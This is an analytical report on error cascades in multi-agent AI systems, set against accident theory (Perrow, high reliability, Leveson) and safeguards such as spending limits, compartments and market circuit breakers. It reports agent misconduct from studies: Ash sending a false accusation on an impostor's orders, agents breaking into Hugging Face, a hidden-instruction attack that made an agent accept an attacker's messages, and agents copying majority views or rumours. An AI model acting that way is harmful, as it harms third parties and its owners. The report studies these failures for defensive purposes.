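In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, each with up to four agents. They tested 260 combinations of team structure, model and type of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams and single agents had matching computing budgets.

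| Team structure | How the agents work | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separately, and a program joins their outputs | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | They debate with one another | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, and they also exchange some messages | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator directs them and checks their work | 4.4 |

These figures are estimates of how much extra work the agents did because of coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced. They do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as one agent. That would be impossible, because single agents failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, and even a team that failed every task would not have doubled that rate. The failure rate rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

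*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same caution. If a team fails whenever any one of its n agents makes an independent error, it can fail at most n times as often as a single agent, or four times as often for a team of four.

The independent teams' mistakes accumulated in the joint result, but this was not a cascade either, because the agents never exchanged messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues also found no clear relation between error amplification and success in a regression that controlled for other features, such as the teams' efficiency.

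Teams of agents did much better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator that divided up the work had a success rate 81 per cent higher than a single agent's. On Minecraft planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Those tasks required steps in a fixed order, which is one of Perrow's signs of tight coupling, and dividing them among agents used up effort on messages. Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

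A coordinator can either stop an error or spread it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a model of spreading errors to teams arranged as stars, chains and meshes. In this model, an error grows at first if

βρ > δ,

where β is the strength with which errors pass along a link, ρ the spectral radius of the table of links and δ the rate at which agents correct them. Errors quickly reached nearly everyone in teams built around a hub and spread more slowly in decentralised ones. This seems to contradict the finding that centralised teams contained errors best, but the outcome depends on whether the hub notices the error before passing it on.

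If each of four agents makes an error on one task in ten, the team will average 0.4 errors per task, and the coordinator has to catch three-quarters of them to match a single agent's error rate. With ten agents, it has to catch nine-tenths.

### Agents that copy the majority

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow earlier choices even when they can judge for themselves. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended any it approved of. Agents in the comparison group decided alone, while those in the other groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The study used 13 models and 168,480 agents, with up to 720 agents in each group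 that saw the counts.

Groups running on the same model ended up with different hit songs. When the list ranked songs by popularity, a song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted its later success better than its appeal to agents deciding alone did. This held for all 13 models, although those 30 agents were only about 4 per cent of each group.

People in the original experiment had also followed the crowd, but in 15 of 16 groups the songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal in the second half. Among agents with the ranked list, the average change was close to zero. The agents' recommendations also departed further from independent judgement than people's did, by a factor of about four with a ranked list and about nine without one.

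The comparison with people is approximate. People listened to real recordings, decided how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four songs. Allowing agents to read 12 songs reduced the herding, which suggests it came partly from how little they could check. There was also no correct answer, so following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake.

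More capable models copied less. With the ranked list, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B departed from independent judgement more than eight times as much. But the earlier finding was that more capable models share more of their errors, so upgrading the models in a group might reduce copying but make the agents more likely to start with the same mistake.

Copying also occurs outside the laboratory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that found a small public wiki in June 2026 and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. It chose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message by copying what it could see, mostly on the page it was viewing. The probability that an agent chose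 an option was close to that option's share of what was visible.

Under this rule, agents choose an option about 60 per cent of the time if it makes up 60 per cent of what they see. Its share therefore stays the same on average, so an early accident neither grows nor fades. If the same rule applied to a false claim, the group would keep repeating it until something from outside changed the page. But De Marzo and colleagues observed names and wording, and agents may be more careful about claims they can check.

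In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed and considered a rumour. The rumour was accepted in more than half of the decisions, both when the agents voted and when another agent acted as judge, even though the judge could read the original material. The agents' reports rested on the same evidence, though they looked like separate confirmations.

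*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a news team in which some agents retrieved stories quickly, others checked them in depth and one wrote the summary. The summariser sometimes accepted a false story, possibly because it followed the majority. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

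### When groups correct errors

The clearest example of one agent correcting another involved Doug and Mira. A researcher separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work, Doug recognised the request and warned Mira that it was an attempt to probe their systems. The two agreed on a stricter policy and asked their owner for guidance. Mira had already moved the file by then, so the warning could only help with later requests.

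Shapira and colleagues observe that agents can pass on unsafe practices the same way they pass on useful skills. Doug had earlier taught Mira how to download research papers, and Mira adapted the instructions when they did not work on its machine. Ash shared the link to its manipulated constitution just as readily.

Doug's warning was useful because it rested on separate evidence, the request Doug itself had received. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a group's conclusion is only as trustworthy as the strongest independent check on it. A program that must pass a set of tests gets such a check. If another language model is the judge, the agents' agreement and the judge's approval can both rise without the answers becoming more accurate.

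Voting works best on single questions with a definite answer. In longer tasks, each agent acts on its own understanding of the situation, and these understandings diverge. Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the agents' understandings overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions. The agents are then no longer answering the same question, so their errors tend to compound instead of cancelling out.

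### How much time would people have had?

Few of these experiments measured elapsed time. Niu and colleagues counted rounds, Kim, Gu and colleagues counted tokens, and Hashemi and colleagues recorded the order in which agents acted. Without a generation time (the time it takes to spread from one agent to the next), even a measured reproduction number cannot show whether people could have stopped the spread.

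*Agents of Chaos* does report some timings, and its agents were often slow. By default, their software prompted them to look for new work every 30 minutes. An agent that reads its email only at these check-ins will see a new message after 15 minutes on average, and this delay adds slack between agents. In practice, the check-ins often failed, and people started most of the agents' actions. The slack came from unreliable software and cautious agents, so improving either could remove it.

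People could step in once they noticed a problem. One researcher pressed Ash for more than an hour to make amends for publishing names, until it agreed to leave the chat server. Its owner reversed that decision with a single message. In another case, an owner shut down Flux because two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and later learned that a person had been prompting them. Shutting down an experimental agent by mistake did little harm, but a company might hesitate longer before stopping agents that handle its payments.

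A false alarm sent by Ash also shows that quick detection can come too late. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was dangerous and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes several of them asked about the message. By then it was too late to stop them from reading the accusation.

It is also easier for people to intervene in these experiments than it would be in an agent ecosystem. A single research team controlled the machines in *Agents of Chaos*, and each of the other laboratory groups also had one operator. Most groups had two to six agents. Hashemi and colleagues' groups were much larger, but their agents acted one at a time and saw only a count of earlier choices. The public wiki had thousands of agents, but the analysis covers what they copied, not how long anyone took to notice them.

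These experiments give better evidence that errors can spread among agents than that errors spread too fast for people to stop. None of them tested the second claim directly. Researchers could do so by planting a harmless fault among agents that belong to separate companies, without warning the staff, and timing how long it takes somebody to notice, find the right owner and stop the spread.

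## Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow called system accidents inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, although he expected them to be rare. Many of his critics accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but doubt that the risk is as hard to reduce as he claimed.

### What "inevitable" means

A small risk that never goes away becomes a large one over a long enough time. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and each year is independent of the others, its chance of at least one accident in 100 years is

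1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. Over 500 years it is more than 99 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to many systems running side by side. If a hundred companies set up their agents in ways that each carry this risk, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will have an accident within a single year.

The result depends on the yearly chance staying the same. Suppose experience lowers it by a twentieth each year, from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, then to 0.90 per cent. The yearly chances then never add up to more than 20 per cent, however long the system runs, and the chance that an accident ever happens is about 18 per cent. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in its note on *Normal Accidents*, interprets Perrow as saying that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to improve safety. The total chance rises every year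 even in the improving system, but it approaches certainty only if people cannot keep lowering the yearly chance. Perrow accepted in *Accidents, Normal* that engineers might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

The figure of 63 per cent also doesn't measure severity. It would be the same whether the accident spoiled a bakery's flour for one day or stopped a country's payments. Perrow pointed out that a catastrophe needs further coincidences. After the Bhopal disaster, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 chemical releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years, but the other conditions for such a disaster had been missing each time. If one accident in 50 became a catastrophe, the system with a 1 per cent yearly risk of an accident would have about a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe in 100 years.

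### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did hazardous work with very few accidents. Their main examples were US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their work, and that of the organisational psychologist Karl Weick, became known as high-reliability theory.

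Weick and his colleagues found that people in these organisations worry constantly about failure and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from errors, and defer to whoever knows most about a problem. Aircraft carriers have a strict chain of command, for example, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, such organisations use different authority structures in normal, busy and emergency periods. This is a possible answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control, since an organisation that cannot have both at once might still switch between them.

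*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the organisations that high-reliability researchers studied were not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so controllers can correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. Both are loosely coupled, so the paper concludes that their safety supports Perrow. The high-reliability researchers also reported that staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity.

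The method is also flawed, because the researchers chose organisations for their good safety records and so could not tell whether less safe ones followed the same practices. Even the aircraft carriers' safety record is open to dispute. Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

The objection about coupling only partly answers the optimists. Air traffic control is loosely coupled because people made it so, with the separation rules that Perrow himself credited. High-reliability theory's examples may therefore be weak evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe, but they do show that organisations can create slack and maintain it for decades.

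### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's normal accident theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. He took high-reliability theory seriously, and wrote in a passage quoted in *High-reliability organizations* that its supporters did not naively believe people could be perfectly rational. But he found that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

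According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan added two reasons for pessimism. People in large organisations have limited time and information, so they often match solutions to problems almost by chance. Groups within an organisation also have their own interests. In the nuclear forces, these interests made training ineffective and often prevented people from learning from accidents. Production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety.

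But near misses do not settle the dispute. *Machine Failing* (2024), a Texas National Security Review article on military software, describes a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the US missile warning computers and a circuit failed briefly at a ground station. The United States took the first steps towards retaliation before it discovered the mistake. Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take Sagan's near misses either as evidence of luck or as evidence that the defences worked.

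The lack of an accidental nuclear detonation in more than 60 years is also weak evidence of how likely one is. If the yearly chance were 1 per cent, 60 years would pass without a detonation about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if the chance were 0.1 per cent. The record therefore favours the smaller risk, but by less than two to one.

### Is the theory too vague to test?

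In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, that it seems to be wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy. He adds that attempts such as Sagan's to extend the theory with ideas about power and group interests replace it instead of expanding it.

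The objection about definitions is well founded. Perrow put mining on the complex side of his chart but called it a linear system in *Accidents, Normal*. He also admitted in a footnote to the chart that he might have judged some systems' complexity and coupling partly from how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that complexity and coupling cause those accidents. He said a proper test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not yet examined.

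Leveson and colleagues test Perrow's chart against accident rates and find that it fails. Commercial aircraft are in the chart's dangerous corner but have very few accidents, while mining is in a safer corner and has historically been very dangerous. This test is not quite fair to Perrow, because he was predicting system accidents and expected ordinary component failures to be far more common everywhere. Leveson and colleagues also cite chemical plants as a dangerous industry that he classed as safe, but his chart puts them beside nuclear plants.

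Perrow's narrow definition also makes the theory harder to disprove. He did not count the Challenger space shuttle disaster or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. But excluding every avoidable accident makes the rest inevitable almost by definition. The theory makes a real prediction only if it implies that some serious accidents would still happen after people had taken every reasonable precaution.

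Perrow replied that bad management makes system accidents more likely, because production pressure causes more small failures, which then have more chances to interact. He thought careful owners would have fewer system accidents, but still some.

The most useful criticism of Perrow for AI agents is that he classified whole industries, whereas Leveson and colleagues would classify each system by its design. Nuclear plants differ widely in how much slack they have, and so do arrangements of agents. On this view, nobody can say whether AI agents in general are prone to normal accidents, but people can judge a particular arrangement.

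### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson and colleagues think both theories wrongly treat safety as a matter of reliable parts. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander although every part apparently worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which the engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

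A system can be reliable but unsafe. A chemical plant may run without interruption while poisoning its neighbours. Leveson and colleagues therefore define safety by limits on the whole system, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and see accidents as failures to enforce those limits. Engineers, managers and regulators all help to enforce them.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this approach to AI and sets out four conditions that a controller, whether a person or a machine, must meet. The flour example shows how hard these conditions are to meet in an agent ecosystem.

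| Condition | What a controller needs | What the bakery's owner has |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A safety limit to enforce | A limit on the bakery's own orders |
| Action | A way to change what the system does | A switch for the bakery's agent only |
| Observation | A way to find out the system's state | A record of the bakery's orders, but not the mill's |
| Model | An understanding of how the system behaves | Perhaps no idea that the haulier's agent exists |

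The owner meets all four conditions for one agent but none for the ecosystem. The mill's owner is in the same position. Leveson and colleagues warn that when several people control the same process, each may assume that another is dealing with a problem. Their approach could help a payment network or marketplace that can see and limit what many agents do, but it would help much less where nobody has that power.

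On systems within one organisation, Perrow and Leveson disagree less than they seem to. Like Leveson, Perrow recommended simpler designs with more slack. He noted that Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and he doubted that the people who choose risky systems would accept that loss of efficiency. Leveson and colleagues think the sacrifice is often smaller than managers expect. In their analysis of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because of the extra rework, and made the design much less safe. Putting safety first from an early stage improved both the schedule and the budget. These results are projections from a model of the programme, not observed outcomes.

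Designers don't have to foresee every accident to prepare for one. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody can list all the ways it might sink. But lifeboats help only if there is time to reach them, so the comparison is least reassuring for the fastest cascades.

### Decisions made years earlier

*Machine Failing* traces military accidents to how armed forces buy software. Contractors often write it from a fixed list of requirements, and its users try it only near the end, when changes are expensive.

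In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Years earlier, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

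Before Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friend from foe, but nobody had fixed the problem. In one of the shootdowns, the crew had about a minute to decide. Even careful operators could do little about a weakness built into the system.

*Machine Failing* argues that these cases challenge both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, because the two theories concentrate on what happens once a system is in use. This is less true of Perrow, who listed design first among the things that can fail. One possible explanation of the Vincennes disaster fits his theory well. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new tracking number and assigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who asked about the old number would then have received data on the American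 aircraft, which really was descending. *Machine Failing* argues that the designers should have foreseen this and added an alert. They could have, but the need for one is easier to see after an accident.

The cases are few, all American, and mostly chosen because something went wrong. *Machine Failing* also accepts that each accident had several overlapping causes. The argument still applies to AI agents. The bakery's owner did not train the model, write the software around it or choose what the mill's agent accepts, and those choices largely determine how long the owner has to notice a mistake.

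### Getting used to warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had recorded hot gas damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly break a safety rule without disaster until breaking it seems normal. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the launch should have required proof that it was safe.

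Past success is poor evidence that a practice is safe. A practice with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 59 per cent chance (0.9^5) of going five years without one. If a company then drops another check because nothing has gone wrong, it will raise the yearly chance. Perrow's theory explains why some risk remains even in a careful organisation, and Vaughan's explains how that risk can grow without anyone choosing to increase it.

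Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face the same conditions. The companies compete to release models quickly and treat earlier releases without disaster as evidence of safety. Warnings may not reach the people who make decisions, and the companies largely design and run the tests meant to restrain them. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, shows how such self-testing can fail. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

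Barkett and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The record supports one part of their account well, because early warnings about the agents' message board had not reached the leaders who dealt with a related failure in July. The record is weaker evidence that those leaders had come to accept such warnings.

The comparison with past disasters has the same weakness as the studies of reliable organisations, in reverse, because all three cases that Barkett and colleagues chose ended badly. Perrow had warned that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", because the evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest comparing successive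 versions of the companies' safety policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and competitors' moves if they are drifting. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC* and reject the idea that famous disasters came from interactions nobody could have foreseen. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards but did not act on them, often because their organisations discouraged bad news. The repeated leak at Three Mile Island is one such case. But in a large organisation somebody will have warned about almost anything, including many dangers that never caused harm. A warning found after a disaster therefore does not prove that people could have known beforehand which warning mattered.

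### Could rival firms' agents be as reliable?

The leaders of the organisations that La Porte studied agreed on their goals and gave priority to both safety and performance. The owners of agents in an ecosystem have no such agreement, since the bakery wants cheap flour and the mill wants to sell it at a high price. They might still agree on a narrower goal. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme exists only to prevent submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. Leveson and colleagues report that in 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme because of a hull failure. They think the programme works partly because flooding always ruins the mission too, so safety rarely conflicts with other goals. Rival banks would likewise all lose if a payment network stopped. But unlike the Navy, banks compete with each other and have no shared chain of command, so they would need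 somebody else to enforce the agreement.

Shared goals do not guarantee safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the habits of a reliable organisation, such as sharing discoveries and dividing up work, and used them to break into another company.

Open reporting seems more achievable because rival airlines already do it. In the United States, the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects anonymous reports and does not assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry, and it publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend similar bodies for AI. Reports would not stop a cascade that lasts a minute, but they could lower the chance of another each year. Reports may help less with AI than in aviation, because AI companies often replace their models within months, while air traffic control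 had changed little in the 30 years before Leveson and colleagues wrote about it.

Passing authority to whoever understands the problem best is the hardest practice to copy, because no one can order every company's agents to obey that expert. An agent that accepted such orders from strangers would also be easy to abuse. Ash, for example, sent its false alarm on an impostor's orders.

Agents could more easily copy the sailor's right to abort a landing, because refusing to act requires no authority over anyone else. Leveson and colleagues explain that this right works on a carrier because the sailor can only make the situation safer, and there is usually no other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off on another runway. Similarly, if the mill's agent refuses an order ten times the usual size, the worst likely result is a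 delayed delivery. If hundreds of trading agents stop buying because prices look strange, each avoids a loss, but the price may fall further for everybody else.

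## What gives people time to respond?

A safeguard can help people stop a spreading fault in time by lowering the fault's reproduction number, lengthening its generation time, shortening the time it takes to notice, or making the harm easier to undo. Owners pay for safeguards even when nothing goes wrong.

| What changes | Safeguards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | Spending limits, compartments, variety of models | Lost orders and connections, extra testing |
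| Generation time | Compulsory delays, rate limits, spare stock and capacity, human approval | Slower business, idle money, staff time |
| Delay before detection | Staged software releases, agent identification, activity logs | Later updates, less confidentiality |
| Ability to undo harm | Clearance periods, cancellable transactions, backups | Doubt about whether a deal will stand |

When activity crosses a limit, a circuit breaker automatically halts or slows it. The pause or slowdown can lower the reproduction number while it lasts and give people time to think.

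### Limiting how far each fault spreads

If safeguards block a share b of the transmissions between agents, R falls to R(1 − b). The cascade dies out if the result is below 1, so b has to be greater than

1 − 1/R.

If each bad order leads to an average of R more, bringing R down to 1 requires stopping a third of bad orders when R is 1.5 and two-thirds when R is 3. Two independent checks that each stop half of the bad orders would together stop three-quarters, enough to bring an R of 3 down to 0.75. But if both checks run on the same model, the second may approve almost everything the first approved, and R would stay close to 1.5.

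A spending limit is the simplest safeguard of this kind. If the bakery's agent cannot order more than twice the usual amount of flour, its tenfold order never reaches the mill. Fixed budgets also lowered costs in the beer game. The limit will sometimes block a large order the bakery needs, and it will not catch a stream of small mistakes.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends such limits for AI agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), its advice includes capping in advance how much damage one agent can do, and checking every sensitive action against a rule written in code. Such a rule still works when the model has misread a figure or accepted a false message as true.

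Owners can also divide agents into *compartments* and restrict the links between them. Suppose an ecosystem has 100 compartments of 100 agents, and R inside each is 1.5, so a large cascade reaches about 58 of the agents in a compartment. If each affected agent has a 1 per cent chance of passing the fault to another compartment, the 58 agents cause 0.58 crossings on average, and the cascade dies out after a few compartments. If the chance is 5 per cent, they cause 2.9 crossings. Some of those won't start a large cascade in the new compartment, but enough will for the fault to keep spreading.

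*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) cites MedSentry, a study in which medical agents that shared a common pool of messages were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised groups absorbed local errors. But owners who separate agents into compartments lose some useful connections, and agents can get around the barriers. The security company Zenity Labs showed this by hiding instructions in text that an agent read, after which the agent set up a new chat connection and accepted messages from the attacker's bot. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, therefore recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list. Nagaraj and Lee add that cutting the technical links is not enough if agents in different compartments can still persuade one another.

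Using a variety of models protects against a fault in any one of them. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for companies that run many agents, recommends using different models for critical tasks. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should act before problems occur to limit how many institutions depend on any single model.

The evidence on shared errors suggests that using a variety of models helps less than its supporters might hope. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that prompts that trick one model into ignoring its safety rules often work on others too. A malicious message might therefore get through a varied group. The company also has to test and maintain several models, and some will be worse than the best one available.

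### Adding time between steps

A delay between an agent's decision and its effect lengthens the generation time. If every action in the earlier example of a 45-second cascade had to wait another minute, the same growth would take about 23 minutes (22.7 rounds of 62 seconds). The delay does not change R, so it helps only if somebody uses the extra time to respond. Reid and colleagues recommend compulsory delays for shared marketplaces where many agents may react to one another. If only one marketplace introduced delays, it might lose customers to a faster rival.

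Rate limits, which cap how many actions an agent may take per hour, also slow a cascade. Spare stock does the same for physical goods, but it ties up the owner's money, and part of the benefit goes to customers who do not pay for it.

Human approval can stop a fault completely, but people can review only a limited number of requests. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour. If a company's agents make 1,000 requests an hour, checking them all takes 34 reviewers, while checking the largest 3 per cent takes one. Reid and colleagues recommend requiring approval for purchases or bids above a set value, though they accept that this makes the system slower and harder to expand. The approval rule also has to cover irreversible actions that cost little, such as deleting a file.

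### Maas's recommendations

Maas warned in 2018 that regulators should not rely on a human supervisor alone. He argued that without broader measures, human supervision at best "sets up an operator to take the fall" and at worst adds another source of error. He borrowed Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone*. A supervisor who could not realistically have prevented an accident may absorb the blame for it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

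He recommended reducing the system's coupling or its opacity instead. Regulators could limit an AI system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions its makers intended it for. They could also encourage companies to use varied AI designs, share incident reports and make AI decisions easier to explain. He called these ideas largely speculative but thought them more practical for AI than for nuclear power, because software is easier to reconfigure than a reactor.

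For AI agents, reducing coupling looks easier than reducing opacity. A marketplace can delay orders without understanding the models that place them. Explaining one model's decisions would help its owner but would not show how different companies' agents affect each other.

Maas also repeated Perrow's objection that safeguards can cause accidents. Automatic monitors and shutdowns may make a fault harder to locate, and people who trust them may take greater risks. In one case from the history of market halts, safeguards made a failure worse.

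### Market halts since 2010

US share markets have had automatic halts since 1988, but the Flash Crash of 2010 was not broad enough to trigger them. The five-second pause that preceded the recovery came from a separate rule of the futures exchange. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes a five-minute pause, approved by the regulator in June 2010, in any large company's shares after a sharp price move. A pause began only after somebody had traded at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set one off.

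In 2013, a rule called *limit up-limit down* replaced these pauses. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 per cent or more either way, depending on the share's price. If the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

Exchanges also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

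The 7 per cent rule took effect four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The times and closing figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Index at close, compared with previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

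The halts quickly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option. Although the institutions had prepared together for years, the futures exchange CME had no automatic connection to the share markets' signal. Its staff heard on a conference call that a halt had begun and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in these gaps.

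The Working Group concluded that the halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence was that prices became steadier soon after trading resumed. But its members represented the exchanges and FINRA, and trading firms advised them. They also had no similar market without halts for comparison. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than the level that had triggered the halt. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before the halts and thought it would probably have been fine without them.

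Fifteen minutes is long enough to check the news and reconsider an order, but it may be too short to diagnose a software fault. Knight Capital's staff still misunderstood theirs after more than fifteen minutes.

### When safeguards made a fall worse

On 24 August 2015, worries about China's economy caused a sharp fall in US shares. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the main index future had dropped by its 5 per cent limit before the share market opened at 9:30 a.m. At that limit, its price could no longer show how much further investors expected the market to fall.

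When the market opened, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed trading in many shares. The delays disrupted *exchange-traded funds*, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by comparing the two. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the funds' holdings were not trading at the open. The funds' prices fell rapidly, which set off the newer limit up-limit down pauses.

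The market had 1,278 halts that day. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that funds accounted for about 85 per cent of them. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) explains that the exchanges made matters worse by halting and reopening in different ways. They later agreed on common procedures.

Perrow had this kind of interaction in mind. One rule protected individual shares but removed the information that kept the funds' prices sensible, and the resulting price falls triggered another rule. The safeguards did not cause the initial drop and cannot explain everything that followed. A fund that holds Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though New York's opening rules did not apply to its holdings.

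AI agents could have a similar problem. If the mill's agent automatically stops quoting prices during a disturbance, the bakeries' agents may estimate the price of flour from much worse information. A halt in one part of an ecosystem is safer if the other agents know about it and stop relying on what that part normally supplies.

### The rush to sell before a halt

A halt might also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model investors who cannot trade during a halt and so must bear the risk of further bad news. As the market approaches the threshold that triggers a halt, some sell early to avoid being trapped. Their selling lowers the price and makes the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to sell. Researchers call this the *magnet effect*.

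Chen and colleagues compared the model with index futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As they had predicted, volatility and trading increased as the market approached a halt. But prices usually swing more during a large fall anyway, so the pattern alone does not prove that fear of the halt caused it.

China's experience in January 2016 also fits the model. A new rule that halted the market after a 5 per cent fall was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the rule may have interacted with China's daily limits on individual share prices. By one measure, the tendency of a share's price to move towards its daily upper limit was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of a general halt. The finding rests on a small group of shares.

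By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short pauses on two European markets and found that trading gradually slowed before them. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reported that traders also held back just before the US halts of March 2020. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, concluded that nearly three decades of research had not settled whether halts work.

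The length of the halt might explain part of the disagreement. Investors have less reason to fear a pause of a few minutes in one share than a closure of the whole market. But that would not explain the March 2020 finding, and Chen and colleagues studied the same market over a longer period.

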